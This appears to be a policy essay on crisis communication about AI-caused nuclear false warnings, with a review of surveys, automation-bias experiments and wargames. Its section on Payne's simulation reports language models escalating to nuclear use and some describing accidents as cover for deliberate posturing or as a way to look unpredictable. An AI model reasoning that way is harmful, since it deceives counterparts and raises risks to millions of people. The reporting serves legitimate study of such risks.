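A channel for AI warning anomalies first needs a rule for when to send a report. If governments reported every suspicious detection, the messages would be frequent and would reveal a lot about their sensors. Reporting each of NORAD's 78 threat conferences in 1979 would have meant a message about every five days.

A message could also cause alarm. If State A tells State B that A's software has reported an attack from B, B learns that A may be about to retaliate. If A has done nothing that B can see, it may be safer for A to check the warning and keep quiet. A better trigger for a message is an alert step that the other side might notice, such as starting bomber engines, taken in response to an unconfirmed warning. Officers could apply this rule without knowing whether AI had caused the problem.

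The duty officer in the national military command centre should be able to send the first message. Leaders would approve the wording in advance, leaving the officer to fill in the times and alert steps. This might suit Beijing better than an open telephone line, because its leadership would have settled the wording beforehand. The message might read:

> Our warning system has reported a possible attack. We have not confirmed it. Since 03:02 UTC, bomber crews at two bases have started their engines. No aircraft has taken off. We will send another message by 03:15.

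It does not name the sensor, and it gives no cause because the officer may not know one. It also does not ask B to lower its guard. Both governments would translate the standard phrases beforehand, so nobody would have to translate them during an incident.

Each message would carry a number, the time and a digital signature, which the recipient could check against a key exchanged in peacetime. The signature would show that the message came from the sender's equipment and that nobody had altered it, while the number and time would let the recipient detect an old message resent by a third party. Text is safer than a voice call because software can now imitate a leader's voice. The equipment should also be separate from the warning network, or one intruder could create a false warning and forge the explanation.

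B's equipment would confirm delivery automatically. An officer would then acknowledge the message, ideally within two minutes, without having to accept that it was true. A would send its next message at the promised time even if it had nothing new to report, because a missed update would alarm B. A final message would announce the end of the alert and give a date for a fuller explanation.

### Thirty minutes in a crisis

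Suppose A and B are in a serious crisis, and A's fusion model misclassifies sunlight on high cloud as five intercontinental missiles. The times below are invented, though the half-hour flight time is realistic.

| Minute | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model reports five launches from B | Nothing unusual |
| 2 | Bomber crews start their engines | |
| 4 | An officer opens the raw infrared images and doubts the report | |
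| 5 | The duty officer sends the first message | The equipment confirms delivery |
| 7 | | An officer acknowledges the message, and intelligence reports activity at A's bomber bases |
| 10 | | Commanders consider moving mobile missiles out of their bases, but decide to wait |
| 13 | Radars find nothing where the missiles should be | |
| 15 | Officers cancel the warning, send a second message and order the engines off | |
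| 22 | | Intelligence reports that the bases are quiet again |
| 30 | The predicted time of impact passes | |

The message matters most between minutes 5 and 10, when B has to interpret what A's bombers are doing. If the duty officer had needed a minister's permission and sent the message at minute 15, B's mobile missiles would already be on the road. A's satellites might have seen them leave, and A's leader could have taken the movement as confirmation of the original warning. In practice, the message therefore has to arrive before the rival's first visible countermove, which may come long before the reported missiles are due to land.

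The message cannot correct A's own mistake. If A's leader believes the model and orders retaliation at minute 16, B's denial of an attack will have little effect. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A could still tell B how many missiles it had fired and that it would fire no more. This might persuade B to limit its response, but the channel would already have failed in its main purpose.

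A suspected submarine attack leaves much less time. If the missile might land after 12 minutes, A's leader may have to decide at around minute 7, just as B's officer is acknowledging the first message. But an alert often lasts longer than the warning that caused it. On 3 June 1980, American bomber crews stayed on alert for 18 minutes after NORAD had judged the information false, which would have been plenty of time to send Moscow a standard message.

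### Who should be at the other end

Three kinds of link already exist between some nuclear rivals, and each suits a different part of the job.

| Link | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use in a false warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | The recipient can order forces to hold back | Leaders may be asleep, travelling or unwilling to talk | A personal assurance if the alert continues |
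| Military link | Duty officers see warnings and alert steps first | Governments often cut military contacts to show displeasure | The first message |
| Risk reduction centre | Trained staff send standard messages every day | It has to pass urgent news to military commanders | Updates and the later explanation |

For speed, the first message should go between military command centres, with an automatic copy to the other two links. A risk reduction centre would be the best host if its staff could reach the command centre within a minute or so, because its daily traffic keeps the staff in practice and the equipment in use. The United States and China have no publicly known link of that kind, so their planned military memorandum looks more useful for the first message than the AI channel.

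CATALINK is a proposed link that more countries could share. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, describes its aim as preventing conflict or escalation through "a resilient global communications system". In the concept the institute has promoted, leaders would send short encrypted messages from a simple device. The messages would travel over a mesh of radio and other links that would not depend on the internet and could reroute them if one link failed. The hardware and software would be open source, so each government's engineers could examine them or build their own.

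Linking every pair of the nine nuclear-armed states separately would require 36 lines, and many pairs have no line today. A single network could connect all nine and carry a message to several capitals at once, which would help if, for example, an Indian alert worried both Pakistan and China. It might also spread an embarrassing admission further than the sender wanted. Open designs are easier to trust than foreign chips, but governments would still have to check that the devices they received matched the published design.

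Even on a resilient network, a government can refuse to answer, as China did when Washington called in February 2023. A written message has an advantage over a telephone call in such cases, because a government that does not want to be seen talking can show the message to its commanders without replying. The agreement should state that the sender must never treat silence as a sign of attack. Frequent test messages would help to distinguish a broken line from a deliberate refusal to reply, provided the two governments kept testing when relations were bad.

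### Reassurance from an attacker

A state preparing a nuclear attack could use the channel to claim that its bombers were moving because of a computer fault. If the lie led the victim to wait ten minutes before responding, the victim might lose missiles it could have moved or launched. The threat of losing the channel afterwards would not deter a government that had already decided to start a nuclear war.

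Repeated false alarms could also make a state easier to deceive. Egypt held a series of exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise. A state that sent several messages about software faults in a year might have bad software or might be training its rival to ignore its alerts.

The recipient can limit the damage by never cancelling a warning from its own sensors because of a message. Its officers would keep watching their satellites and radars, and would use the message only as a reason to check before taking steps that could frighten the sender. This protects a state well if it has a secure second-strike capability. The objection remains strong for a state that depends on launching its missiles within minutes, because it cannot wait for further evidence.

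The sender can make a message more credible by tying it to steps the recipient can observe. Suppose state B thinks there is a 10% chance that state A's bomber alert is the start of an attack. A message from A blaming a fault should leave B's estimate at 10% if an attacker would be as likely to send it as an honest state.

Now suppose A also promises to turn off the engines and keep its mobile missiles at their bases. An honest state would keep this promise 90% of the time, but an attacker only 10% of the time, because doing so would make its forces less ready and more exposed. If B sees A keep the promise, the chance of an attack falls to

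(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

If A breaks the promise, the chance rises to 50%. B learns something useful in both cases, which it would not from words alone.

The step has to put an attacker at a disadvantage. A state planning to strike with silo missiles or submarines would lose little by switching off its bombers' engines. If 60% of attackers would do so, seeing the engines stop would reduce B's estimate only to about 7%. Keeping mobile missiles at their bases and submarines in port is more convincing, because an attacker expecting retaliation would want to disperse them.

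An honest state may hesitate too, since it doesn't yet know that the warning is false. It will find it easier to stop raising its alert level than to lower it, so a sensible first message would promise no further steps for a short period. A could then stand its bombers down once the radars had found nothing. Satellite images may not confirm this quickly, because a satellite may not pass overhead for hours and clouds may hide the base. Aircraft already in the air could turn back and broadcast their positions, which radars and ordinary receivers could pick up within minutes.

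### When nobody knows that the model is wrong

A government cannot report a mistake it has not noticed. Agahi discusses the danger of using AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them, and points to the 28 February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. Whatever part AI played in that strike, people confident enough to fire are unlikely to warn anyone of a possible malfunction.

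The trigger described above deals with part of this problem, because A's officer reports an unconfirmed warning and an alert step without having to decide whether the model has failed. But a fusion model that corrupts the infrared and radar pictures together could make a false warning look confirmed, and A would then have no reason to send the message.

B could speak first in that case. If it saw A's bombers preparing, it could tell A that it had launched nothing, that it had noticed the alert and that its own mobile missiles were still at their bases. A would have good reason to doubt that B had launched nothing. It could check the missiles' location with its own satellites, but only if its officers could see images that the faulty model had not processed. The channel therefore also depends on each side keeping an independent source of warning.

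### Explaining the warning afterwards

The post-incident exchange needs different people and a slower timetable than the first message. If the first message had to explain the cause, officers would either delay it or guess. India's explanation for its 2022 missile accident changed over time, which shows how unreliable an early account can be.

Governments could send a provisional report through the risk reduction centre after three days and a final one within 60 days, then answer questions at a regular meeting. The US-China AI dialogue might be a suitable forum for that meeting between the two countries, even if its trade officials could not handle the original message. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that left out sensitive details.

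A completed form for the imagined false warning might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What a rival might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 03:00 to 03:20 UTC, to the nearest ten minutes | The lighting, weather or exercise that confused the system, and how long officers took to resolve it |
| Region | Suspected launches from eastern B | Which satellites or radars were watching |
| Alert steps | Bomber crews at two bases started engines; no aircraft took off | How A's forces respond to a warning of this size |
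| Broad cause | Software that combines sensor data, including AI | Where a deception might work |
| Remedy | An officer now checks each sensor separately; retesting is complete | Whether A's response will be slower in future |
| Withheld | Sensor names, alarm thresholds, model design, test scores and the exact conditions | Little, if A always withholds the same items |

The categories of cause should be few and fixed in advance, such as sensor data, software, communications, human procedure, outside interference and "not yet known". The reporting state should also be able to mark a field "withheld". This would be less reassuring than an answer but much better than a lie, because a rival that discovered one lie would have reason to distrust every later message.

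### What the form could reveal

Even such a bare form could help someone trying to fool the system. The sun moves about a quarter of a degree each minute, so an exact time would let B work out almost precisely where the sun stood when the model failed. Rounding to ten minutes would leave a range of about 2.5 degrees, but it protects less if B already saw the bombers start their engines and recorded the time.

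B could also compare the report with its own secret activities. If B had been jamming a radar or testing a decoy at 03:00, it would learn from the report that the attempt had worked. A could reduce this risk by withholding the cause whenever it suspected interference, but B might infer that suspicion from the omission.

If A reports only the alert steps it thinks B observed, B learns what A knows about B's intelligence gathering, but if A reports every step, it may disclose some that B missed. The best compromise is probably a fixed list of large, visible actions, which A would report whether or not it thought B had seen them.

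Several reports together could reveal a pattern that no single report would. Suppose A files ten reports over the years, and seven describe false warnings in the same season. If the seasons were equally likely, chance alone would produce a cluster at least that large only about 1.4% of the time. B would reasonably suspect that seasonal light or weather affected A's sensors. A should assess each new report together with the earlier ones, and fix a repeated fault before describing it.

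Hashes could protect incident logs from later rewriting, as they could the findings of a fail-safe review. If A sent B a hash of each section of its internal log on the day of the incident, it could later release the section on alert steps and keep those on sensors secret. The released section would have to match its hash, so A could not alter it after learning what B knew.

### Blame and exploitation

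A government that admits an error gives its opponents something to use against it. American officials treated Brezhnev's questions about the 1979 false warning as propaganda, and a modern rival might publish a confidential report to embarrass the sender. The agreement could bar both sides from publishing reports without consent and specify that a report is not an admission of legal responsibility. It could also have both governments file the same kind of report, so that neither looks uniquely careless.

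NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and the regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. Pilots can trust the system partly because NASA does not enforce the rules. Nuclear rivals have no neutral body with access to both sides' warning systems, so a similar promise not to penalize reports would depend on each government wanting to receive the next report.

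Exploitation is a more serious problem than embarrassment, because admitting during a crisis that the warning system is failing could tempt a rival to attack before engineers repair it. The first message should therefore describe the unconfirmed report and the alert steps without revealing whether any sensor is out of service. In the later report, A could describe a weakness only after fixing it, so the remedy field should record completed work.

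A state with a small, vulnerable force may still decide that silence is safer. It could accept a narrower duty to send only the first message when its forces have visibly moved. Its rival would already know that something was happening, so a brief message about an unconfirmed warning would reveal very little, while leaving the rival to guess could provoke the attack the state fears.

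## Wargames, surveys and expert exercises

The case for rules of conduct depends partly on how people react to automated threats, machine advice and unexpected messages. Real crises offer few examples, so researchers have studied these reactions with surveys, simulations and tabletop exercises. The results are most useful for judging the rule that no machine may order a launch, and least useful for judging hotlines.

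### A nuclear threat over Estonia

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, people keep control of the weapons, while in the other, Russia has switched on an AI system that will launch automatically if its sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

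The researchers ran the experiment three times:

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| What each person read | One version | One version, with milder wording | Both versions, in random order |
| Did automation make Russian nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
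| Did it make people less willing to cross Putin's red line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No |

In the first survey, 20% of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human one. But 42% to 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version.

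In the first survey, the researchers also explicitly told respondents that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped this sentence from the later surveys because a real system might let people override the computer. The public still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

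The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them more cautious even though they thought a Russian nuclear strike equally likely in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, since nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make it easier to explain to voters why Britain had backed down. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers set out to test a different one, that automation makes a threat more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), by the same researchers, summarises the three surveys as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the second effect appeared among MPs.

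The public's answers matter too, because politicians pay attention to them. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and British and American government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a country that had none, and made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible to them. A government may therefore find it easier to give in to an automated threat that also frightens voters.

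### Why a state might automate, or pretend to

A nuclear confrontation resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A leader who threatens nuclear war has trouble committing in the same way, because carrying out the threat would probably be suicidal and everyone knows the leader can still back down. A computer, however, will follow its program whatever the consequences, unless the program takes them into account.

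This gives a state a reason to automate, but the machine may also launch by mistake. Automation pays only if

d × V > a × L

Here d is the increase in the chance that the rival backs down, V is the value of winning the dispute, a is the added chance of an accidental launch, and L is the loss from the war that follows. Suppose that V is 10, L is 1,000 and d is 0.09, the figure from the MPs. This d is only a rough stand-in, because the 9 points describe the opinions of individual MPs, not the chance that Britain would back down. The left side is then 0.9, so automation is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 0.09% chance of an accidental launch, or about one in 1,100 crises. To show with 95% confidence that a system was that safe, engineers would need roughly 3,300 trials under realistic crisis conditions without an accidental launch.

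A state that bluffs by announcing a system it has not built runs no risk of that system launching by accident, so a is zero. If its rival thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the system is real, and the effect shrinks in proportion, d falls to 0.03 and the gain to 0.3. With these numbers, bluffing is better than building any system that adds more than a 0.06% chance of an accidental launch.

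Schwartz and Horowitz expect a claim to have some effect unless the rival dismisses it completely. A state could strengthen the claim by demonstrating the system or making public or private statements about it. It might also stay deliberately vague, as the United States does about whether it would defend Taiwan. But their surveys do not show how well a doubtful claim would work, because intelligence agencies confirmed the threat in both versions.

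Bluffing about having an automated system can also go wrong. A rival that believes the bluff might build its own system or attack the command links the imaginary one would need. In a crisis, the rival would also have to worry that any unusual movement of its own aircraft might trigger the bluffer's supposed system.

### What this means for the launch rule

The surveys show that some states would give up a possible source of bargaining power by accepting the rule against autonomous launch authority. States therefore have reasons to automate besides the fear of losing their leadership in a first strike. Even a state with plenty of submarines could want an automated threat to help it keep territory it had seized.

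An automated threat can coerce a rival only if the rival hears about it. A state that had promised never to give a machine launch authority could not make such a threat without announcing that it had broken its promise. Verification is therefore less of a problem for this use of automation than for a secret retaliation system. The rule could also bar states from claiming or hinting that a machine has launch authority. Rivals could check that promise by listening to what the state told them.

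A government that has just invaded a NATO member may not care much about breaking a pledge, and doing so publicly might even make it look more determined. The researchers chose Russia for their scenario partly because it could plausibly make such a threat, and they note that it has not publicly pledged to keep humans in control. The rule would do more to stop a cautious government from drifting into automated threats than to restrain one already prepared to risk nuclear war.

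The incentive may also be weaker than the public surveys suggest. Schwartz and Horowitz call it "somewhat limited" because the MPs, who have more influence over policy, did not find the automated threat more credible. On the other hand, the researchers had expected automation to make the British public more hostile to Russia and more supportive of military spending, which would be a political drawback for Russia. The first survey found no significant effect of this kind, perhaps because any Russian nuclear threat already alarmed people so much that automation added little.

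### How readily people follow AI advice

The pledges on human control assume that a person will catch at least some of a machine's mistakes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily 9,000 adults defer to AI, with 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

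The participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten more rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

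Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology, while people with more know its limits. Participants changed their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when testing was still under way.

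A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice may be right. The participants also had reason to doubt themselves, since they got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right and guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart might sensibly listen to an extensively tested adviser. An experienced warning officer should do better than the participants did, but may also face data that no human can interpret quickly without software.

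### Army cadets and better training

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, offered a small amount of course credit, and got 236 complete responses. They compared these with the responses of 702 people from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

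The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time, compared with 23% for the civilians. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made little difference to the cadets, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing. The cadets were also more sceptical of AI in general. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

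Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Another likely reason is that the cadets needed less advice because they were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilian sample also came from nine countries and was collected in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of training.

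Still, the cadets' response to the testing description is encouraging for rules on decision support, because it suggests that future officers will take account of what they are told about a system's reliability. That information has to be true, though, since a single unsupported sentence changed the cadets' behaviour in this experiment.

Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when an automated aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An early-warning system is right almost all the time because it almost always correctly reports no attack, so its operators could lose the habit of questioning it long before it makes a serious mistake. Exercises could include deliberate errors to maintain that habit, but the test data would have to be kept off live screens, which NORAD failed to do in 1979.

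Both too much and too little trust in automation have contributed to deaths in combat zones. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings added to the problem. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Officers therefore need an independent way to check AI, and a rule that merely encouraged them to distrust it would be a mistake.

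### Language models as nuclear leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

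Payne also built in accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of being more extreme than the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident was told it was an accident, and the opponent just saw a harsher move. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

### What the 95% counts

News of this study spread with the figure 95%, which stands for two different things. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling, meaning nuclear alerts, posturing and demonstrations. In the same announcement, Payne applies it to games that "saw tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side used smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Both figures are correct, because 20 of the 21 games met each description:

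| What happened | Share of games |
|---|---|
| At least one side signalled | 100% |
| Both sides signalled | 95% |
| At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons | 95% |
| At least one side reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | 76% |

The 95% figure for tactical use is the share of games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons on at least one turn, not how often the models chose them. Payne's figures for each model imply that 32 of the 42 sides, or 76%, used tactical weapons at some point. Some of these uses may have been accidental, because the figures count what happened after any accident, not just what the model chose. Of the three times a side reached all-out nuclear war, two happened because an accident escalated a less severe choice by GPT-5.2, and Gemini chose it deliberately in the third.

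The sample is also small. Even if the 21 games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 76% under the same rules.

### What the simulation can and cannot tell

The rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but a model that backed down alone could expect to lose territory. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender. This might reflect a tendency of the models, but avoiding those actions is also a reasonable way to play under these rules.

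GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended appearances and in all of its appearances with a deadline. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who wants to use a language model to advise leaders in a crisis, because a model that recommends restraint in a test without a deadline might recommend a strike when told that missiles will land in ten minutes.

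Earlier studies had similar findings. Payne cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. This difference is a good reason not to treat a model's choices as a forecast of what a real leader would do.

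Real leaders know they, their families and millions of others could die. They also have advisers, allies and generals who may object. Language models have learned from a great deal of Cold War writing about nuclear strategy, some of which treats battlefield nuclear weapons as usable. Payne suggests that this writing, or the models' lack of fear, could explain why they used nuclear weapons so often. But Payne also points out that leaders' restraint since 1945 may be less dependable than it looks, because no crisis may have tested it severely enough.

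The simulation is even weaker evidence about warning software, because a launch detector does not choose a response or try to win territory. The games also contained no false warnings, since both sides always learned which actions the other had taken. Officers who receive a false warning have to work out whether anything has happened.

The accidents are more relevant to an incident channel. A model that had caused one could have used its public statement to explain it, but some described an advantage in not informing the opponent. GPT-5.2 described its own accident as a chance to look unpredictable, and Claude wrote that an accident could cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Human leaders could make the same calculation, but a standard message that a duty officer sends within minutes would leave them less time to do so.

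### A tabletop exercise with officials and AI researchers

Experts who meet in person can discuss problems that a survey does not cover. For a 2023 study by Wehsener and colleagues, the Institute for Security and Technology held roundtables, two workshops and a tabletop exercise with funding from the US State Department. Participants included senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House, as well as AI researchers from industry. They spoke on condition of anonymity.

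Players advised the leader of a fictional country during a crisis involving four states. Over successive rounds, they decided whether to bring AI into their nuclear systems, responded to a rival doing so, and dealt with AI that fused data, supported decisions and selected targets. They also faced attacks on the decision-support system.

The players trusted human sources of advice more than machines, though the study did not measure by how much. Some participants thought people overestimated the accuracy of human intelligence. Many players were willing to leave the AI systems on during the crisis to see how well they performed, but did not want to rely on them. The players readily accepted a tool for reducing casualties, but were much more divided over one that estimated the risk of escalation.

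Policymakers and engineers also used the same words differently. AI researchers used "explainability" to mean technical methods for making a model's output understandable. Policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. In a crisis, a president who asked whether a warning was "explainable" might get a confident yes from someone using the technical meaning, even if no expert could say how the model had reached its conclusion.

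Several players worried that rivals would skip testing in the rush to deploy AI. They saw a benefit in helping rivals test better, since more reliable systems make nuclear war less likely. But they recognised that sharing too much about testing could help a rival improve its military systems. The technical participants thought states could agree on open testing standards without revealing sensitive methods. This is similar to the argument for describing test procedures while keeping the results secret.

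Some players suggested telling the adversary that their own AI systems were still in development. The adversary would have trouble knowing whether this was honest reassurance or a lie. A lie would be the reverse of an automated nuclear bluff, because the state would be claiming less automation than it had.

The exercise is good evidence of what well-informed Americans would ask, but weaker evidence of what governments would do. No Chinese or Russian team took part. The researchers also thought the results would probably have been very different if all the participants had been decision-makers with little technical knowledge, which is closer to what a president would face in an emergency.

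### What the appendix ranks

The study's appendix sets out possible confidence-building measures on scales that are easy to misread as ratings of how well each would work. The scales actually run from less effort and international collaboration to more. These are some of the examples at each end:

| Area | Less effort and collaboration | More effort and collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | An official says the United States will not build an AI version of Dead Hand | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement on their use of AI |
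| Human control | An official says every launch-related AI system will have a human in the loop | States agree to require a human in the loop for certain systems |
| Testing | The United States adopts its own standards for nuclear systems | States agree on standards and allow inspections |
| Tampering with data | A government department works with companies to detect it | States agree on security standards against it |
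| Crisis communication | An ambassador sends a WhatsApp message to a counterpart about an incident | The American president calls Russian and Chinese leaders on a shared hotline |

Measures that take more effort are not always more useful. A joint inspection of an AI model might take years to negotiate and still be less useful than a standard message between two command centres. A WhatsApp message would take even less effort, but the recipient would have no secure way to confirm who had sent it.

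The scales also group together measures with very different histories. Hotlines, risk reduction centres and joint data centres all appear as options for improving communication. The United States and Russia have kept their hotlines and risk reduction centres working for decades but never managed to open their permanent joint data centre in Moscow.

### Later expert work

Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 experts from around the world, a large majority of whom thought that emerging technologies such as AI raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. Because the survey only collected opinions, it cannot show which safeguards would reduce the risk.

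Later meetings have taken up some of the problems that the 2023 exercise exposed. American and Chinese specialists have worked through Brookings and Tsinghua University on a glossary that addresses confusion over terms between countries as well as between professions. This work also includes Chinese participants, whom the American exercise lacked.

The firebreak exercises planned by the European Leadership Network and its partners would be more useful for choosing specific rules. The network's published account describes the plan but gives no results. To be informative, the exercises should compare teams that have a given firebreak with teams that do not. They should also include real attacks as well as false warnings, because if every warning were false, a firebreak that delayed every response would look like a success.

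### Untested: hotlines, pledges and disclosure

None of these surveys, simulations or exercises compared otherwise identical crises with and without a hotline, or varied whether a rival had signed a pledge on human control or disclosed how its warning system worked. The aircraft experiment came closest by varying what people knew about an adviser's testing, but that adviser was on their own side and had no reason to deceive them.

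An experiment on incident messages would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could show officers a report that a rival's bomber crews have started their engines during a crisis. Half the officers would also receive a standard message in which the rival states that it has an unconfirmed warning and that no aircraft have taken off. The officers would then choose whether to disperse their own mobile missiles. In some versions the message should be false, to measure the danger of false reassurance.

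Finding enough participants would be harder. If about half of them would disperse the missiles without a message, the smallest effect that the experiment could reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √(0.5 / n)

where n is the number of people in each group. This gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. With 58 people in each group, about half the size of the MP sample, the message would have to change the decision by around 26 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point effect would take nearly 400 people per group. Schwartz and Horowitz got round this problem by showing each MP both versions, but officers who saw a crisis first without a message and then with one could easily guess what the researchers wanted to know.

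A similar experiment could test pledges by telling only some participants in the Estonia scenario that Russia had earlier promised never to automate a launch. Comparing the two groups would show whether a broken pledge makes an automated threat less believable or more frightening. Researchers could cheaply run thousands of versions through language models to find confusing wording, but they would need human participants to learn how people react.

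### Where the methods agree and clash

In several of these studies, a small change in wording or framing changed people's or models' choices. The Estonia result weakened when the researchers removed a sentence about the computer making the final decision. The cadets responded to one sentence about testing, and GPT-5.2 escalated far more in scenarios with a deadline. Governments should therefore try out the wording of an incident message on the officers who would read it.

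The studies disagree about how much people trust machines. Players in the 2023 exercise preferred human advice, the cadets treated human and AI advice much alike, and the public's preference in the nine-country experiment depended on the level of testing. The settings may explain much of the disagreement. The players had time to talk and AI researchers to question, while the people identifying aircraft were alone and had seconds to make their first choice. A conference on a suspected missile attack would fall between these, with several officers present but only a few minutes to decide. It isn't safe to assume either that those officers would obey a machine automatically or that they would view it with healthy suspicion, which strengthens the case for giving them an independent source of data.

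The evidence on nuclear threats conflicts more sharply. British MPs became more cautious when a machine controlled the Russian weapons. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions and more often escalated in turn. The MPs are the better guide to human politicians, but they made a single choice on paper and faced no Russian reply. A government that automated its threats because of the survey would be gambling that its rival's leaders would stay as cautious after the first exchange of threats.
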